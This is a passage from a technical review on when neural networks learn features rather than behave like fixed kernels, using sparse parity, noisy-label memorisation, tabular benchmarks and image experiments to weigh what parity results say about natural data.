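None of the three theorems covers a sparse parity on uniform bits. The most important difference between their settings and the default problem, which has 40 dimensions and 1,000 examples, is that the default problem's inputs are further from orthogonal. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, two training points from different classes typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.005, compared with about 0.16 for two random 40-bit strings. A ReLU unit that helps to fit one wrong label therefore also responds to many other strings, and the network needs more units to cancel those responses.

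The low-dimensional experiment by Frei and colleagues is the closer comparison, and in it fitting the noise reduced accuracy. On the (40,3) problem, a network could plausibly reach 100% training accuracy and a clean test accuracy well above 50% but below 100%. Such a network would have learned the rule but made its predictions worse by memorising wrong labels. To measure the loss, one can train the same network on clean labels, or with stronger weight decay, and compare the clean test accuracies.

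The network also has to learn different things in the two problems. Leon describes the delay on sparse parity as the time a small subnetwork takes to form around a few input positions, and the delay on noisy XOR as the time the network takes to shift from fitting single points to learning features that follow the clusters. So a network that overfits benignly on clusters may not do so on parities.

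Some evidence suggests that learned features make it easier for a network to learn a rule and memorise exceptions at the same time. In the model by Farné and colleagues, a network must apply a rule to new inputs and recall the random labels of certain training examples, with a separate score for each. For most fixed kernels, the amount of regularisation that gives the best predictions on new inputs makes recall worse. This conflict persisted for fixed kernels on a version of the task built from CIFAR-10 images, but the representations of deeper trained networks reduced it considerably.

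### A rule hidden under memorised errors

A network's weights may contain structure that its clean test accuracy doesn't reveal. The clearest example is *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026), which trained ReLU networks on a modular arithmetic task with increasing shares of wrong labels. Validation accuracy fell from above 99.9% without noise to below 1% at 30% noise. But networks that solve modular addition typically use units whose weights follow waves, and the most regular of these units kept the correct relation between their waves at every noise level. The paper left open whether anyone could extract a working rule from them.

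Liu and Lu did so two months later with their frequency filter, which keeps only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 for 200,000 epochs. At the highest noise level, about 5,100 training sums had a wrong answer and about 1,300 had the right one, yet the filtered networks were nearly 100% accurate on unseen sums. Two further checks support the view that the rule was already in the weights before filtering. When Liu and Lu replaced each ReLU with a squaring function after training, accuracy on new sums stayed the same or rose, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell. The phases of the filtered waves also satisfied the relation that an exact solution for clean data requires.

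Liu and Lu ranked whole units by how periodic they were, or by how strongly they could affect the output, and kept the highest-ranked ones. This helped when there were few wrong labels, but recovered far less than the filter did. Subnetwork methods, which keep or remove whole units, can't fully separate the rule from the memorised errors because both use the same units.

As networks got wider, their predictions on new sums first worsened near the width at which they could just fit all the training labels, then generally improved beyond it. Stronger weight decay moved this turning point to wider networks.

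The high noise levels possible in modular arithmetic do not carry over to parity. When 80% of the labels are wrong in addition modulo 113, the errors are spread over 112 values, so each wrong answer takes up less than 1% of the labels, compared with 20% for the right answer. A parity has only one wrong answer, so the labels contain no information when half of them are wrong (η = 0.5), and above that a network would learn the opposite of the rule.

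Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar but weaker pattern in image networks trained on partly shuffled labels. With one exception, the networks had a hidden layer from which a simple probe predicted the true labels of new images better than the network did. Untrained features are already useful for classifying photographs, so this is weaker evidence of a learned rule than the same result on a parity would be.

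### Is there a parity counterpart?

The closest parity experiment, in *Learning through Internalization* (2026), addresses a slightly different question. It used n = 25, k = 12 and η = 0.1, so there were about 5.2 million possible subsets. A two-layer ReLU network failed when trained directly on the noisy labels. The experiment then added hints during training. The first hint was the first relevant bit, the second was the parity of the first two relevant bits, and so on. With all the hints, the label is just the XOR of the last hint and one input bit. Later stages of training taught the network to do this computation internally, and it learned the target parity.

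A network of this type can therefore represent a noisy parity that ordinary training does not find. But the hints reveal the relevant bits one at a time, so the experiment does not show that a network that memorises noisy labels without hints already has the parity in its weights.

The equivalent of the frequency filter would be to keep each hidden unit's bias and its weights on the three relevant bits, set its other 37 weights to zero, and measure clean test accuracy again. If this raised test accuracy from 60% to nearly 100% in a network with 100% training accuracy, the hidden layer would have contained the parity as well as the memorised errors.

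This test needs a control because the experimenter supplies S, and even a lazy network, whose hidden weights have barely moved, will produce output that correlates more with the right triple than with the others. The noisy labels agree with the true parity on about 900 of the 1,000 training examples, but with the parity of the best-matching of the 9,879 wrong triples on only about 560, and any model that fits the labels will reflect some of this difference. The experimenter should therefore also apply the filter to the lazy baseline trained with the same wrong labels, and repeat it on the trained network using wrong triples. Only an improvement clearly larger than those in both controls is evidence of feature learning.

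## What a parity result says about other data

The filter on the three relevant bits works only because the experimenter knows S. Nobody knows the relevant features of real data in advance, so several groups have checked whether findings from parities hold on tabular data, images and gene measurements.

### Tables

Tables are the natural data most similar to sparse parity. Each row is an example, and each column is a quantity with its own meaning, such as age or account balance. In a 2022 benchmark, Grinsztajn and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary networks struggle with tables: individual columns are meaningful, but the networks don't favour them over mixtures of columns; many columns are irrelevant; and the label can change abruptly as a column's value changes. Edelman and colleagues noted that sparse parity has all three properties. In 2023 they tested whether greater width and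 sparse starting weights, which had helped on small parity samples, also help on tables.

The experiments used the benchmark's 16 classification tasks with numerical columns, which have 3,434 to 940,160 rows and 8 to 420 columns. Testing used 10% of the rows, and training used between 0.1% and 100% of the rest, with 100 random repeats. The networks had one to three hidden layers, mostly with 100 to 30,000 units per layer. Each unit started with either dense weights or only two or four non-zero weights. The main comparison was with a tuned random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

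Greater width helped almost everywhere. Sparse starting weights helped on some tasks, most clearly when only a small fraction of the rows remained, and two non-zero weights nearly always worked better than four. Unlike in the parity results, networks with one hidden layer did worse than deeper ones on nearly every task, and weight decay had little effect.

This table compares the best network with the best forest on each task, by median test error.

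| Share of training rows | Network better | Forest better | Tied | Median gap in favour of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 tasks | 8 tasks | 1 task | 0.15 points |
| 10% | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 1 task | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 2 tasks | 14 tasks | none | 1.7 points |

The networks therefore lost the most ground on small samples, where the parity results had suggested they would gain the most. Their largest win, on the covertype task with 566,602 rows, is also doubtful. The network's error was 6.3% and the forest's was 19.1%, but the forest's error was already 18.9% with a tenth of the data. This suggests that the forest's settings, perhaps a cap on tree depth, kept it from using the rest. The networks' next largest win was 2.7 points.

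Edelman and colleagues call these benchmarks preliminary and say that comparing networks fairly with tree methods has long been difficult. They suggest that wide networks search for useful units on tabular data as they do on parities. However, they did not train a fixed-feature model on the same data, so the gains from width are not evidence of feature learning.

Two papers from 2026 support the view that tables are sparse problems. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* argues that columns with different meanings and scales have no natural common measure of distance, and that tables typically have few rows for their complexity. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* studies networks that read a whole training table, then predict labels for new rows. It proves that regression with a fixed kernel can't express the best predictor when only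 a few columns matter. If just one column matters, the best predictor scores each column from its values and the labels, and gives the high-scoring columns most of the weight. This scoring would not work on a parity, because a relevant bit alone has no correlation with the label.

### Parities hidden in richer inputs

In 2020 Daniely and Malach built a parity problem from MNIST images. Each input was a strip of k handwritten digits, and the label was whether their sum was even or odd. They trained a network with 512 ReLU units, a version of it confined to the NTK regime, and two models with 512 random features each.

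All the models did about equally well with one digit, but on the parity of the sum of three digits the network reached almost 80% accuracy while the fixed-feature models barely beat chance. If a model judges whether each digit is odd or even with probability q of being correct, and its errors are independent, its accuracy on the parity of the sum is ½ + ½(2q − 1)³. An accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to about 92% per digit.

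The network had to learn to read the three digits and combine them, but it did not have to find out which digits were relevant, because all three were. The random-feature models were also small for inputs of 2,352 pixels, so the NTK version is the more informative comparison.

Feature learning also helped on a continuous version of XOR. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) left one region of the input space out of the training data. Networks with small starting weights learned features and gave the right answers in that region, but lazy networks did not.

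*Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) studies inputs that are noisy copies of a few hidden bits. In its experiments, the label was the parity of three hidden bits. The network saw n inputs in three equal groups, one for each hidden bit. Each input was a copy of its group's bit, flipped with probability p. The flips did not change the labels.

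For a fixed number of hidden bits and a fixed target error, they proved that a simplified form of gradient descent needs at most about

log²(n) / (1 − 2p)²

examples, up to a constant. By this formula, raising p from 0.05 to 0.3 multiplies the requirement by about five. In experiments with ordinary SGD and 1,000 ReLU units, the number of examples needed at p = 0.2 stopped growing once n was large enough. With n fixed at 300, it rose as p approached ½. On uniform bits, the n^(k−1) rule gives 90,000 examples for n = 300 and k = 3.

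The correlated copies make the problem much easier, but they also weaken the test because, as with XOR clusters, a network could succeed by comparing new inputs with stored ones. At n = 300 and p = 0.2, two inputs with the same hidden bits agree in about 204 positions, and two that differ in one hidden bit agree in about 168. These counts typically vary by only about 8, so with a few hundred stored examples the nearest one almost always has the right label.

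Cornacchia and Massoulié also tested their theory on measurements of gene activity in about 12,000 blood cells. Many genes rise and fall together, so the data plausibly consist of noisy copies of a few hidden factors. The estimated strength of the shared signal was 0.29, which corresponds to p of about 0.23 in the paper's model. A network with 128 hidden units learned to tell three types of cell apart. At each training-set size, its accuracy was nearly the same for any number of genes from 200 upwards, as the theory predicts. But cell type is not a parity, and the three types are already well separated in the raw data. The experiment supports the claim that redundant inputs require few extra examples, but it does not test whether networks find parities in biological data.

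### Is parity too hard to be representative?

Learning part of the solution usually improves predictions on natural data but not on uniform parities, so critics can fairly question whether results on such an extreme problem apply to ordinary ones.

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested three models on the same parity with two input distributions. Each input was 500 numbers made by mixing 100 hidden patterns, and the label was the parity of five of the patterns. When each of those five patterns was correlated with the label, the neural network reached high test accuracy and the two fixed-feature models did significantly worse. When all the patterns were independent and equally likely to be present or absent, all three models were close to chance.

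Failure on a uniform parity is therefore a poor predictor of failure on structured data. However, the network still outperformed fixed features when the inputs contained partial hints. It also learned very quickly. A classifier trained on its hidden layer after one gradient step was about 52% accurate, and one trained after the second step was about 100% accurate.

Shi and colleagues found signs that the inputs matter for photographs too. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and used it to label a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and random noise. A second network trained on this mixture learned the image labels well, but learned the noise labels more slowly and less accurately, although the first network had produced both.

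The sample size at which feature learning starts to help also varies between problems. In 2025 Göring and colleagues compared networks with their NTKs on staircase functions, which add up parities of increasing size so that learning each one helps with learning the next. The networks began to outperform the NTKs at about 1,000 examples, and their error was eventually lower by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, a wide convolutional network did about as well as its NTK up to roughly 10,000 examples.

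### Rules that line up with single inputs

Each relevant feature in a sparse parity is a single input coordinate, whereas a single pixel in a photograph means little by itself. A network's ability to pick out relevant coordinates might therefore not carry over to images.

For an ordinary dense network, this matters less than it seems. Gaussian starting weights have no preferred direction, and plain gradient descent does not add one. Rotating all the inputs rotates the weights with them and leaves the distribution of results unchanged, so the network would do just as well on a rotated parity, where every relevant feature is a mixture of all the inputs. Shi and colleagues used patterns that were mixtures of this kind, and after two steps some hidden units pointed almost exactly along the sum of the relevant patterns.

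The argument fails for methods that treat coordinates separately, including sparse initialization, sign SGD and Adam. If these methods improve results on parities, they may also improve results on tabular data, where each column has its own meaning, but there is little reason to expect the same on raw pixels.

### Failure to search and failure to generalise

*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) describes an experiment on images of 13 × 13 grids. Each square was black with probability ½, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units fitted the 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

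The network memorised its examples, but the task was a full parity of 169 bits, which ordinary training is not expected to learn even with unlimited fresh data. The result therefore does not show that the network tends to memorise when it could learn the rule instead.

Small parities largely avoid this problem. Abbe and colleagues trained four-layer networks on parities of 3 and 5 bits out of 50 and found no significant difference between Gaussian starting weights and the ±1 weights that are essential for learning the full parity. A control run on fresh batches then shows whether training can find the rule at all.

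Even this control can't completely separate search from memorisation, because a small training set makes the gradient noisier, which slows the search, and also leaves fewer examples to memorise.

Gradient descent can also fail to find rules other than parities. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, analysed a sawtooth function with 2^(L−1) peaks, which a network with L layers of two units can express exactly. They proved that the number of examples the NTK needs grows as 4^L, while the best possible learner needs only polynomially many. But gradient descent fails to find the sawtooth even for moderate L, so they used sparse parity in their experiments instead.

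### When learned features make predictions worse

Feature learning counts as success in a parity test, but it can increase test error on some other data. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) compared feature learning with lazy training in very wide, fully connected networks on standard image sets, and the lazy networks had lower test error.

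Their explanation is that feature learning with small starting weights or weight decay tends to leave few distinct units, at most about as many as there are training examples. Every ReLU unit puts a kink in the network's output. A few units are enough to ignore an irrelevant coordinate, because they only need zero weights on it. But fitting a function that varies smoothly in many directions takes units spread evenly across all of them, and a few units leave kinks between the training points. Lazy networks keep all their random units and produce smoother functions.

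For smooth targets on a sphere, Petrini and colleagues derived how fast the error falls with the number of training examples. With five input dimensions, ten times as much data should reduce the squared error by a factor of about 316 for the NTK, but only about 56 for a network that learns features. Their experiments on a constant function broadly agreed with these predictions.

On images, the relevant smooth directions are probably small deformations, which shift each pixel slightly without changing what the picture shows. Petrini and colleagues measured how much these deformations changed a network's output compared with random noise of the same size. Lazy networks were consistently less sensitive to the deformations by this measure. The result is specific to fully connected networks, because modern image architectures benefit from learning features.

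Later work supports the idea that the better approach depends on the target function. In Ganguli and Constantinescu's experiments, the NTK matched or outperformed the network on smooth functions. On sparse parity, the network's test error was four to six orders of magnitude lower. That ratio probably exaggerates the practical difference, since a network that has found the exact rule can keep reducing its error towards zero.

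Montanari and Urbani found that learned features can also disappear late in training. A large two-layer network loses them in the phase when it overfits, and this phase starts later in larger networks if the ratio of examples to parameters stays fixed. In their setting, lazy training does badly because it skips some or all of the feature-learning phase. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) traces this unlearning to the output weights, which change more slowly than the hidden weights and can pull the network away from useful directions after the hidden weights have aligned with them. Larger starting output weights reduced the effect. A network that passes a parity test at one point in training might therefore lose its features by the end of a long run on another data set.

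### What to infer from a result

If a network learns a sparse parity from a sample on which a tuned fixed-feature model fails, its architecture and training method can find a few relevant inputs among many without any partial signal. It is then reasonable to expect feature learning on other problems where few inputs matter and the label changes abruptly with them, such as some tabular data. The result does not show that the network will beat other methods on those problems.

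When a network fails to learn a parity, whether it fails even on fresh batches or only memorises a fixed sample, the result applies only to that parity, sample and training method. It doesn't justify predicting that the network will memorise photographs or gene measurements, because correlated inputs and partial signals can make the relevant features much easier to find.

No parity result can show whether feature learning improves predictions on a particular natural data set, or how much of a network's score there comes from learned features. Measuring this requires training the network and a fixed-feature model on that data set at several sample sizes, because the gap between them can differ with size. On CIFAR-10, a comparison at 5,000 examples would have suggested that learned features make almost no difference, but one at the full 50,000 might not have.
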